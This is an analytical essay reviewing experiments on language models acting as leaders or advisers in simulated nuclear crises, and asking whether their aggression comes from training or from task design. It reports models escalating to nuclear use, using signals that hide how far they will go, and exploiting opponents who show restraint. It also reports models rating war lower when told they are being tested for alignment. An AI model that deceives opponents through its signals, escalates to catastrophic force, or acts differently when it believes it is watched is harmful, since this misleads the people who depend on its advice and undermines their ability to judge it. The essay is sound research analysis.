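Hesitation gives people time to find something better. For the first three days of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, most of President John F. Kennedy's advisers found the case for bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba compelling. They didn't work out a naval quarantine until 19 October, and they didn't see the promise of the formula that ended the crisis, an American pledge not to invade the island, until 26 October. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that a decision on the first day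 might have led to much riskier policies. A fast AI adviser might have proposed the quarantine that day, but an opportunistic one would more probably have pointed out that not all the missiles were ready to fire yet, and that they soon would be.

Leaders pass up most windows in the imagined count of 100, so making them slightly less hesitant would lead to many more wars. Suppose an adviser persuaded them to attack in 5 of the 25 disputes where they would otherwise have let the window close. The number of wars would double, from 5 to 10. If the adviser also persuaded them to fight in 7 of the 70 disputes that would otherwise have been settled peacefully, there would be 17 wars. The figures are invented, but in this example changing only 12 of 95 decisions would more than triple the number of wars.

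## Do current language models press harder when the enemy looks weak?

In several experiments, language models have become more aggressive when an opponent looked weak or time was running out, but the effect varies a good deal between models and settings. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) began this line of research with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in which they put models in charge of invented countries and found that most escalated. The most detailed study since is Payne's simulation of nuclear crises, *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026). Payne had each model write an assessment of its opponent before every move, so researchers can check whether a model that noted weakness went on to exploit it.

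### Three models in 21 crises

Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had the stronger nuclear force (1,944 warheads to 347), and the other had the larger army (140 divisions to 16). Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

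On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal announced what it would do, but the action did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over.

The models chose their actions from a 30-step ladder, which Payne based on one by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. From bottom to top, the ladder had eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, eleven forms of diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure, and ten nuclear steps. Payne scored the steps from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only written descriptions, not the scores. The side that took the higher step gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was wider. A lead of five points won the game. Nuclear actions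 had a 5–15% chance of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

Nine games were open-ended and could last 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

Newer versions have replaced all three models. The models Payne tested were also playing leaders rather than advising them. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". In the simulation, whatever a model chose took effect, while an adviser's recommendation has no effect until a person accepts it. A model might recommend milder action than it would order, or harsher action because someone else has to decide. Whether Payne's instructions and scoring encouraged the aggression is a separate question.

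### Threats, tactical strikes and all-out war

Nuclear signalling means threats and displays, such as moving nuclear weapons forward or announcing that their use is under consideration. Tactical use means nuclear strikes on military targets, and strategic nuclear war means an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models behaved very differently at each level.

| | Games in which at least one side did this | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
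|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | Three instances | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be too high, because they seem to include every step that Payne scored at 450 or more. Two of those steps, the threat against cities (850) and the final warning (950), are not strikes.

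GPT-5.2 accounts for two of the three instances of strategic (all-out) war, but it chose neither. It had picked a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents escalated both to strategic war. Payne nevertheless writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose strategic war. Gemini chose the third instance deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according to the instructions, the side that struck first would probably survive.

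Press accounts have often confused these levels, partly because the paper has two figures of 95%. Both sides used nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and at least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95%. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for signalling in its headline but quotes Payne using it for tactical strikes. The OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), an entry in its log of AI incidents, describes tactical use as nuclear war in its title. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* got the tactical figure right but reported three strategic launches without separating the accidental ones from the deliberate one. Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game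 Simulations* presents the models as advisers, although they played leaders.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, which included symbolic gestures of restraint and an offer of a ceasefire, even when it was close to defeat, though a losing model might fight less hard for a turn. The mildest move the models made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9% of their moves.

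### Now or never

In some of the open-ended games, a rising state challenged a declining one. In each of these games, Payne found models reasoning that the opportunity might not come again and that they should act before the balance of power shifted.

Claude argued this way in both roles. As a declining power, it wrote that it had "limited time before my position deteriorates further", which is the standard preventive motive. But it also called the crisis "my decisive moment" as a rising power, which would normally do better to wait. Claude based this on the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not return. The 100% figure is therefore good evidence that the models will act on a window of opportunity when told about one, but much weaker evidence that they would look for one.

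The models found some opportunities that nobody had pointed out to them. After an accident made one of its moves more escalatory than it intended, GPT-5.2 wrote that this had created a "madman" window, because its opponent might now believe it would escalate unpredictably. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, though the instructions invited it to consider doing so.

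Claude could also be patient. In one game against Gemini, its instructions included a warning that the enemy was preparing a massive first strike and that time to pre-empt it was running out. Claude noted that the intelligence had "significant gaps" and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. On the fourth turn, it wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. Gemini also de-escalated. Claude later used its advantage to build up pressure gradually and won the game.

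### Restraint mistaken for weakness

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, three to Claude and one to Gemini. It rarely carried out its threats. By Payne's count, it made 241 conditional threats in the whole tournament, compared with Claude's 34. Opponents learned that they could escalate without much risk, even though GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear force.

In one game, the main issue was whether allies would see their leader back down. By the thirteenth turn, Claude had used a tactical nuclear weapon, while GPT-5.2 was still only signalling. Claude, which went on to win, wrote that GPT-5.2 consistently backed down "when faced with nuclear reality" and called the turn "the decisive moment to break their resolve". According to Payne's main results, Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models, although an appendix gives the record as 7–0.

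Claude's signals also hid how far it would go. At the lower steps of the ladder, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which built trust. At the middle steps, from 200 to 500, its actions went beyond its signals 70% of the time, so an opponent that relied on those signals would often have been underprepared.

This is the clearest sign in the study of a model pressing harder because its opponent looked weak. GPT-5.2 was unlikely to hit back in these games, unlike in those with deadlines, so pressing harder was not a mistake. A competent human strategist might have reached the same conclusion.

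| GPT-5.2 | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Record against other models | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Record against Claude | 0–3 | 3–0 |
| Games in which it crossed the tactical threshold | 17% | 100% |
| Median score of its highest step | 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between threatening cities and a final warning) |

In one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on the eleventh turn and needed only about one more point to win outright. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat and not carried it out. Claude wrote that this "suggests their resolve may be cracking". It noted that desperation might change GPT-5.2's behaviour, but forecast nothing worse than a demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities, and won outright. Under the rules, Claude would have lost little ground if it had forecast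 this threat and matched it.

Claude made a similar error in a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits. For five turns, GPT-5.2 had fought a conventional campaign and done what it announced each time. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would keep fighting conventionally and do what it announced on the last turn, but it used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. GPT-5.2 had written that a nuclear strike could bring retaliation but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

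Gemini also mispredicted GPT-5.2's moves. On turn 19 of a 20-turn game, it forecast that fear of Gemini's nuclear superiority would keep GPT-5.2 to conventional weapons. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 did choose a threat, a final warning, which became an attack only because of an accident. Payne nevertheless counts this as a serious failure of prediction.

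In each of these games, a model assumed that an opponent that had shown restraint before would do so again when the opponent was about to lose. In the island dispute, A's adviser would make the same mistake if it told A's leaders in August that B would back down because it had backed down in May. By August, B might have nothing left that it could safely give up.

Opponents seldom yielded to pressure, so a model that expected them to was usually wrong. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of 285 conditional threats. After a move at or above the tactical threshold, they did so 18% of the time according to Payne's main text and 14% (four of 28 cases) according to an appendix.

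### What the deadlines changed

Near a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated when it was losing and had no turns left to recover, whether or not its opponent looked weak. This was closer to Japan's gamble in 1941 than to opportunism. A leader with such an adviser would have to be most wary of its advice when things were going badly.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 also exploited its reputation for restraint to surprise its opponents, but does not claim to know whether this was intentional. The evidence for a deliberate trick is weak. In the 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 chose the tactical campaign it had just signalled. Gemini was surprised because both sides moved at once and it could not see the signal in time, and the further escalation to all-out war was an accident.

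Other differences between the games may also have contributed to GPT-5.2's improvement from no wins to 75%. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, and in some of them the models were told that their country's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 also faced Claude, the strongest player in open-ended games, in three of its four open-ended games but in only three of its eight games with deadlines. Its record against Claude still went from 0–3 to 3–0, so the change in opponents can't explain all of the improvement. In two of GPT-5.2's six wins, an accident had made its last move more severe. Knowing when the game would end also made every model attack in Chupilkin's repeated game of first strikes.

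Several of Payne's other totals are inconsistent, although the differences don't change the overall findings. The main text gives the share of games that ended in a knockout as 86%, but its breakdown shows 19 out of 21, or 90%. An appendix lists eight comeback victories in one place and twelve in another. With only 21 games, one or two results can change any of these percentages substantially.

### Two copies of Claude

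When Claude played against itself, the game lasted only seven turns. By the fifth turn, one copy was 3.95 points behind and close to defeat. It wrote that it could not win a purely conventional contest. On the seventh turn, it threatened its opponent's cities, while its opponent made a more limited nuclear threat against military forces. The copy that had been losing won outright.

Each copy had rated the other's threats as highly credible. Payne argues that this made both less careful, because each side answered a believable threat with a bigger one. Deterrence theory would normally predict more caution. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played the full 40 turns and never went beyond the first level of nuclear signalling.

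The pairs played different scenarios, which weakens the comparison. Claude's game was about a rising power challenging a declining one, and GPT-5.2's was about keeping the trust of allies. Payne also writes that the Claude game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, but this figure probably refers to signalling, because the same table lists the sixth turn for the GPT-5.2 game, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. One game is weak evidence, but the question deserves more tests because two rival governments could easily buy the same commercial model.

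### Exploiting a cooperative opponent

An earlier study used a much simpler game with far more decisions. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from the same three companies in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

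After each round, the match ended with a fixed probability that the players knew. This probability determines whether exploiting a cooperative opponent pays. Suppose the opponent cooperates until someone betrays it and then defects for good. Let d be the chance that the match continues after each round. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − d) on average, while defecting throughout is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is better if

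3 > 5(1 − d) + d, which simplifies to d > 1/2.

Cooperating with this opponent is the better strategy when the match has a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, but not when the chance is 75%.

In the main tournaments, two models played alongside ten standard computer strategies, and the most successful players gained extra copies in the next phase.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
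|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

In the shortest matches, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third of five phases. Defecting was sound play in those matches, so Gemini's defections there do not show that it was too aggressive. The models' behavior after successfully exploiting an opponent is more informative. With a 25% chance of the match ending, GPT-4o mini went back to cooperating 56% of the time, compared with 13% for Gemini. Some of Gemini's repeated defections may have been defensive, because many of the standard strategies retaliate in the next round. But Payne and Alloui-Cros also found that Gemini would keep exploiting players that went on cooperating.

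Claude 3 Haiku took part in only one tournament, where it was the most forgiving of the three models. It went back to cooperating 65% of the time after exploiting an opponent and 63% of the time after an opponent had exploited it.

The parallels between these results and the nuclear crises seem limited, though Payne finds them striking. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative as matches got shorter, whereas GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when a deadline approached. Claude 3 Haiku was forgiving, but the later Claude Sonnet 4 took full advantage of a restrained opponent. A government could not safely assume that a company's new model would behave like its previous one.

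### Changing the odds and nothing else

None of these games varied the enemy's weakness alone. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) came closer. GPT-4o mini played the leader of a nuclear-armed power and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it favoured ordering an intervention within a month. Chupilkin wrote five scenarios, including an invasion of a neighbour and the defence of an island, and varied seven facts in each. Each combination was run 100 times, which produced 64,000 answers with an average score of 35.

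| Change in the scenario | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support of 65% instead of 25% | +25.6 |
| Chance of a quick victory at least 70% instead of at most 30% | +22.9 |
| Window of opportunity closing soon instead of stable for a year | +1.1 |
| More civilian deaths | −5.7 |
| Greater economic damage | −6.5 |
| More military deaths | −7.6 |
| Universal instead of limited international condemnation | −8.9 |

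GPT-4o mini was much more willing to attack when it was likely to win, but whether the chance was about to disappear made little difference. In the island dispute, news that B's missiles were gone would have affected its decision far more than the date of their return.

The model also took costs into account. The four costs together lowered the score by about 29 points, more than a high chance of victory raised it. Each cost had two to three times as much effect when victory was likely as when it was not. An opportunistic adviser of the kind that leaves out B's submarines would behave differently. But the scenarios listed the costs for the model and gave deaths only for the first month, so they could not show whether it would have considered a longer war, or B's allies, without being prompted.

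Four other models, which Chupilkin tested only on the invasion of a neighbour, gave quite different results. A closing window raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 19.3 points, while a high chance of victory lowered it by 7.7. Chupilkin suspects the drop occurred because the model had trouble with the scenario. GPT-4o almost never favoured war, and a closing window raised its average score only from about 1 to 3. Chupilkin suggests that closing windows may affect more capable models more, although two old models are not enough to establish a trend. The effect of a high chance of victory ranged from −7.7 to +24.9 across models, which is hard to reconcile with Chupilkin's description of the results as remarkably consistent.

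The paper's discussion of closing windows also contains an error. According to the text, a closing window mattered in the scenarios about pre-emptive war and a separatist island, but the effects that stand out in the results table are for pre-emptive war and the defence of a partner, and both are under three points.

### Models that recommend

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave models a role closer to an adviser's. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country in 151 scenarios written by experts, and put each of 9,514 versions of the questions to every model five times. The eight included GPT-5.2, which was also in Payne's tournament, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than the tournament's other models.

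About half of the scenarios were crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Gemini recommended using them most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude never did. These rates look far lower than those in Payne's games, but a model has many chances to cross a threshold in each game and only one in each benchmark answer.

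Jensen and colleagues varied which country received the advice, but not the enemy's weakness or the time left to act. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers to North Korea and 10% of answers to the United States. If the models were simply opportunistic, they might be expected to encourage the strongest country most, since its rivals are weaker. The lower US figure doesn't rule out opportunism, though, because a strong country can exploit weakness without nuclear weapons, and the models may have been following what they had learned of each country's military doctrine. When advising China, for example, they sometimes cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

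A second group of 25 scenarios bears more directly on preventive war. In each, a state had to decide how strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme, and the text warned that its own survival was in danger. Every model recommended the middle of three levels of intervention most often. DeepSeek recommended the highest level more often than any other model, but in only 9% of its answers. Claude did so in less than 1% and recommended no intervention in 48%. At least in this format, a warning about a rival's future strength did not usually lead to the most forceful advice.

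In the crises, three of the eight models became more likely to choose a nuclear option when added text said that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was one possible response. The increase was 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no clear change. Because the two statements were added together, the experiment can't separate the effect of the danger from the effect of mentioning a strike.

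A model's five answers to the same crisis question all matched only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. A test for opportunism would need to allow for this variation. If an adviser suggests talks while B's defences are working and a strike once they are down, it could be responding to B's weakness, or its advice might have varied as much if the question had stayed the same.

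## Does the aggression come from the model or from the task?

A model may press a weak opponent because of its training or because of the task it is performing. If the cause is training, every government that buys the model gets the same bias, and only the developer can remove it. If the cause is the task, a staff officer could remove the bias by rewriting a few lines of instructions, or introduce it without noticing.

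### What Payne's rules rewarded

Payne's tournament is useful for studying the effects of the task because its results were extreme and its rules are public. Territory decided the winner unless a game ended in surrender or mutual destruction, and the side that took the more escalatory step gained territory. *AI Arms and Influence* describes territory as a stand-in for any advantage that one side can gain only at the other's expense.

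Such a game has no bargaining range. Fighting wore down both sides' forces but left the prize intact, so no deal could make both sides better off, and a concession only lost ground. The models never conceded anything, but a player who understood the rules and wanted to win would not have conceded either.

Another rule rewarded the first use of a nuclear weapon. A threat against the enemy's cities counted for 350 points, the same as a lesser nuclear threat, until one side made a tactical nuclear strike, which raised it to 850. Against an opponent fighting an all-out conventional war (100 points), the threatening side's lead would grow from 250 to 750 points, and it would gain three times as much territory. The models did not see the scores, but they could see territory change hands after each turn.

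The rules also penalized mutual destruction too little. Payne lists it as a possible ending but mentions no extra penalty, and a commenter in nick238's forum thread *Shall we play a game?* objected that it was no worse than an ordinary defeat. Suppose a leader who waits is certain to lose, while a nuclear strike offers a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of mutual destruction. If losing is worth 0, winning 1 and mutual destruction −D, the strike is worth 0.3 − 0.1D. Striking is always better if D is 0, but a leader should refuse if D is above 3, as it surely would be in a quarrel over mineral deposits.

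GPT-5.2's nuclear strikes just before a deadline were good strategy by the game's standards. But it never ordered all-out war. The rules allowed it, so that restraint probably came from the model.

### What the prompts added

The prompts given to the models pushed in the same direction. Each of Payne's seven scenarios describes what a leader would lose by failing or backing down, and none mentions any gain from compromise. In the contest over minerals, there is "no partial victory". In the standoff, the opponent grows stronger with every day of inaction, so the opportunity to act shrinks.

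The prompts also named State A the aggressor in every game, and this role seems to have mattered. Accidents could happen only after a nuclear move, and State A had 34 of the 46 turns with accidents. Payne attributes this to the aggressor's more frequent nuclear moves. But State A also always had the larger nuclear arsenal and the smaller army, so it may have turned to nuclear weapons because it was the aggressor or because they were its main strength.

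When Claude played a rising power against a copy of itself, it cited an instruction that does not appear in the scenario text in the paper's appendix. On the first turn, it wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". On the seventh, it gave this instruction and its role as aggressor as reasons to press its advantage. Elsewhere in the paper, Payne quotes what seems to be the same sentence from the seventh turn without the words about the instruction. The scenario text in the appendix does call the crisis "your moment to challenge the established order".

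The line may come from a part of the prompt that the appendix omits. Payne's public code reportedly contains at least one such line. According to a complaint quoted in nick238's thread, that line described nuclear options as things that "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". Claude may instead have made the instruction up, but that seems less likely, because it used the same words six turns apart, and Payne does not describe the models as seeing their own earlier reasoning. If the line was in the prompt, Claude was following instructions; otherwise it invented a closing window, which would be a worse fault in an adviser.

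Some of the restraint came from the prompts too. In the first-strike scenario, agencies reported "with high confidence" that an attack was coming, but the background briefing for State A rated State A's intelligence as only moderate, and Claude's caution drew on that briefing. Gemini also appears to have been State A when it launched its all-out attack on GPT-5.2. But Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had by then issued a final nuclear warning three turns in a row, so the model was not the only difference between the two games.

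### Payne's defence

Payne anticipated the charge that the prompts had primed the models to replay the Cold War. Given the same profiles and scenarios, the three models behaved very differently from one another, so the prompts cannot have dictated the results. Each model also played both sides and, according to Payne, kept its own style on both. Payne adds that a familiar historical setting is useful because it lets models draw on what they have learned about nuclear crises.

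This shows that the choice of model matters, but the prompts may still have made all three models more aggressive, by different amounts. Something about GPT-5.2 must contribute to its passivity in open-ended games, because Claude and Gemini did not share it. But all three models refused every concession, perhaps because they played under the same rules. They may also have learned similar habits from similar training texts.

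Comparing models with people on the same task could help separate those two explanations. If people act less aggressively, the task cannot be the whole explanation. Jensen and colleagues cite Lamparth and colleagues, who found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a wargame about the United States and China. However, that wargame had no nuclear options, and Payne's tournament had no human players.

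### The same model on a different task

Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models in Payne's tournament, had already been tested in a very different experiment. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) placed it and other models in a military crisis where they could negotiate, match the opponent or escalate. The riskier options offered larger rewards at longer odds, so all three options had the same expected value. Across three scenarios in English, the models chose to escalate once in 720 valid decisions. In the later tournament, Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in most of its games.

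In a sports scenario with the same odds, the models chose the riskiest play in 86% of decisions when their team was behind, so they were not cautious about everything. They rarely escalated in the military scenario, probably because of the experiment's design as well as its subject. Escalating brought no advantage on average in this experiment, whereas it won territory in the tournament. Each crisis also ended after one decision, with no opponent to strike back. Payne left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often refused to make military decisions, so the remaining models may have been more willing to use force than models in general.

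Wording made a large difference even here. In a border dispute, the models matched the opponent instead of negotiating in 75% of decisions when the text stressed possible losses, but in only 32% when it stressed possible gains. A maritime crisis produced a similar gap, but a trade dispute did not. Leaders of a declining state are likely to describe their situation as a loss, so a model might give them more aggressive advice than it would give their rival about the same balance of forces.

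### A crisis without assigned goals

The most direct evidence that the task can cause aggression comes from *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The paper describes a wargame in which AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old and bitter border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

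League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance slightly in its favour. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games may depend on the objective rather than the model's disposition.

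The second game was a rough test for opportunism, and Red passed. Red gained an advantage over Blue but did not exploit it until given an objective. But the advantage was small, and nothing suggested it would soon disappear. If Red kept its new weapons in the third game, the result may have required both the weapons and the objective.

League and Dawson stress that they ran each version only a few times. If they ran the second and third versions three times each, and three of the six games went nuclear by chance, all three would be games with the new objective one time in 20. Unlike Payne's design, theirs also assigned no goals and let the models invent moves, and they do not know which of these two differences mattered. A fixed menu of moves probably does not explain Payne's results by itself, because Jensen and colleagues also gave models fixed options and most of the answers stayed below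 the nuclear level.

Many governments in a crisis would give their staffs something like an instruction to settle the dispute on the government's own terms. If League and Dawson are right, such an ordinary request could be enough to make a restrained model aggressive.

### What the models have read

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) looks for the cause of the aggression in the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy, by Schelling, Kahn and others, analyse threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after the first strikes, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is worse. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public statements, because deterrence depends on rivals believing the threat. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn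 from them.

Panda and Reddie call this a plausible explanation but acknowledge that nobody can be sure how models weigh such material. They also attribute to Payne the idea that training on human ratings makes models escalate. But Payne suggests nearly the opposite, that such training restrained GPT-5.2 until a deadline made defeat look certain.

In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever was happening in the game, which fits the training explanation better than their own. A model that repeats history like this could recommend an attack because a crisis resembles July 1914, even if the forces are quite different. But training texts cannot explain why Red changed its behaviour between the second and third games, if League and Dawson used the same model in both. Both explanations may be right, since an order to win could lead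 the model to draw on what it has read about winning.

The best evidence that the texts matter comes from changing the language of the prompt. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game over a fictional resource. The rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and a nuclear launch won the game outright. Touchent told the adviser that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent varied the prompt's language and the two sides' shares of the resource, and ran each version 30 times.

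| Share of answers recommending a launch | Losing (10% to 55%) | Even (30% each) | Winning (55% to 10%) | Winning, in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The first three models recommended a launch most often when their own side was losing, and least often when the rival held only a tenth of the resource. This pattern looks more like desperation than opportunism. However, a side's share of the resource measures its score, not its military strength, and the rival was defenceless throughout. GPT-5.2 and four other models recommended a launch in at least two-thirds of their answers in every situation and language.

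To find out what caused the Japanese effect, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the English prompt for the winning side and told it which language to reason in. The model recommended a launch 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English raised the rate from 40% to 93% without adding any facts about the crisis.

Japanese has a family of words for people and objects that survived the atomic bombs. Touchent suggests that reasoning in Japanese leads a model to think more about victims and less about strategy. Even among Sonnet's original English answers for the winning side, only 1 of the 13 that used moral vocabulary recommended a launch, compared with 11 of the other 17.

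This supports Panda and Reddie, because the rules and the balance of forces stayed the same. But Touchent could not inspect the training data, and other languages had no consistent effect. For example, French prompts for the winning side cut Sonnet's rate from 40% to zero and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 53% to 100%. In Payne's risk study, models escalated the border dispute in 12 of 245 decisions in French and in none of 240 in English.

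### One sentence about testing

Models may also behave differently when the prompt says they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 after reading forecasts of its success, public support and costs. In half of the runs, Chupilkin began the prompt with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Every model's rating was lower in those runs, and the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

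The sentence also changed what the models responded to. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, the chance of success had the largest effect on only eight, and civilian deaths had the largest effect on the other 12. This makes opportunism harder to test, because an enemy's weakness matters mainly by raising the chance of success. A model that recognises a test may seem less opportunistic than it would be if a military staff were using it.

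Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. They may have treated the sentence as an instruction to apply human values, which would have changed their objective. That one sentence was enough to change the behaviour of models from 13 developers.

### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one model version and one scenario, in which the objective and the format of the moves would vary separately. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. To measure opportunism, the experimenter would also have to vary the enemy's weakness and how long it will last. In the island dispute, a model advising A could receive briefings that differ in four ways:

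1. B's air defences are working, or they are down.
2. B's new missiles will arrive in three weeks, in six months or never.
3. The model has no stated objective, or it must settle the dispute on A's terms.
4. The model answers in its own words, or it chooses from a menu.

These make 24 versions, so 50 runs of each would need 1,200 answers per model. Everything else should stay the same, including B's latest offer. In every version, the costs of war should be high enough that A does better by accepting the offer than by fighting. Otherwise, a recommendation to attack B when it is weak might be good strategy. The briefing should mention B's submarines and allies only in an annex, so that the experimenter can see whether the model considers them unprompted.

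The explanations predict different results. The figures below are invented and show the share of answers that recommend a strike.

| Explanation | No objective, B strong | No objective, B weak | A's terms, B strong | A's terms, B weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is hawkish | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The model is opportunistic | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| The objective makes it hawkish | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
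| The objective makes it opportunistic | 5% | 5% | 5% | 40% |

League and Dawson's three games fit either of the last two rows, because they never tested the case in the third column of figures, where Red has the objective without the new weapons. With 300 answers in each column, it would be possible to measure to within about 11 percentage points how much the objective changes the effect of B's weakness, which is precise enough to tell these rows apart.

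Varying the missiles' arrival date would show whether the model responds to B's weakness itself or to the limited time left to exploit it. If the model recommends a strike more often when the missiles are three weeks away than when they are six months away, it is responding to the deadline. If it recommends one just as often when the missiles will never arrive, B's weakness alone is enough to prompt the recommendation.

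Given what Chupilkin found, some runs should look like routine staff work and others like a test. The experimenter should also use several models, because League and Dawson argue that rerunning a single model repeats its bias and gives a very precise wrong answer. Even then, the experiment could not show whether a model's bias came from the texts it learned from or from later training on human ratings. A developer could test that by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

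Military officers should read the same 24 briefings. If the order to settle the dispute on A's terms leads them to recommend striking a weak B as often as the models do, replacing the models with human staff would not remove the danger.

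## Would leaders follow such advice?

An opportunistic adviser changes the course of a crisis only if it recommends something the leaders would not have done anyway, and they then do it. In the island dispute, a recommendation to attack in March would change nothing if A's leaders already intended to attack then, or if they read it and went on negotiating. The evidence on the first condition comes from crisis games that both people and models have played. The evidence on the second comes mostly from experiments on recognising targets, which is a very different task from deciding whether to go to war.

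### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds play through a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. The players formed 48 teams and acted as US National Security Council members making recommendations to the president, so they were closer to advisers than the models in Payne's tournament were. In the scenario, many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group. In the second round, an AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan what to do next.

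GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of players in the same game. GPT-3.5's teams showed no statistically significant difference from the expert teams in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 expert teams and 80 simulated ones, the difference would have to be about 18 percentage points to be significant for an action that half the teams choose.

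The models were more aggressive than the experts in only some respects. All three were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Most expert teams that began with de-escalation also turned aggressive in the second round (65%, compared with 73% to 86% for the models).

An adviser could still influence leaders even if it favoured strikes as often as they did. Suppose A's leaders and their adviser would each favour a strike in 20% of crises, but independently of each other. In 16% of all crises, the adviser would then recommend a strike that the leaders would otherwise have rejected. To detect this, an experimenter would have to compare their choices in each crisis, and ideally let the leaders see the advice.

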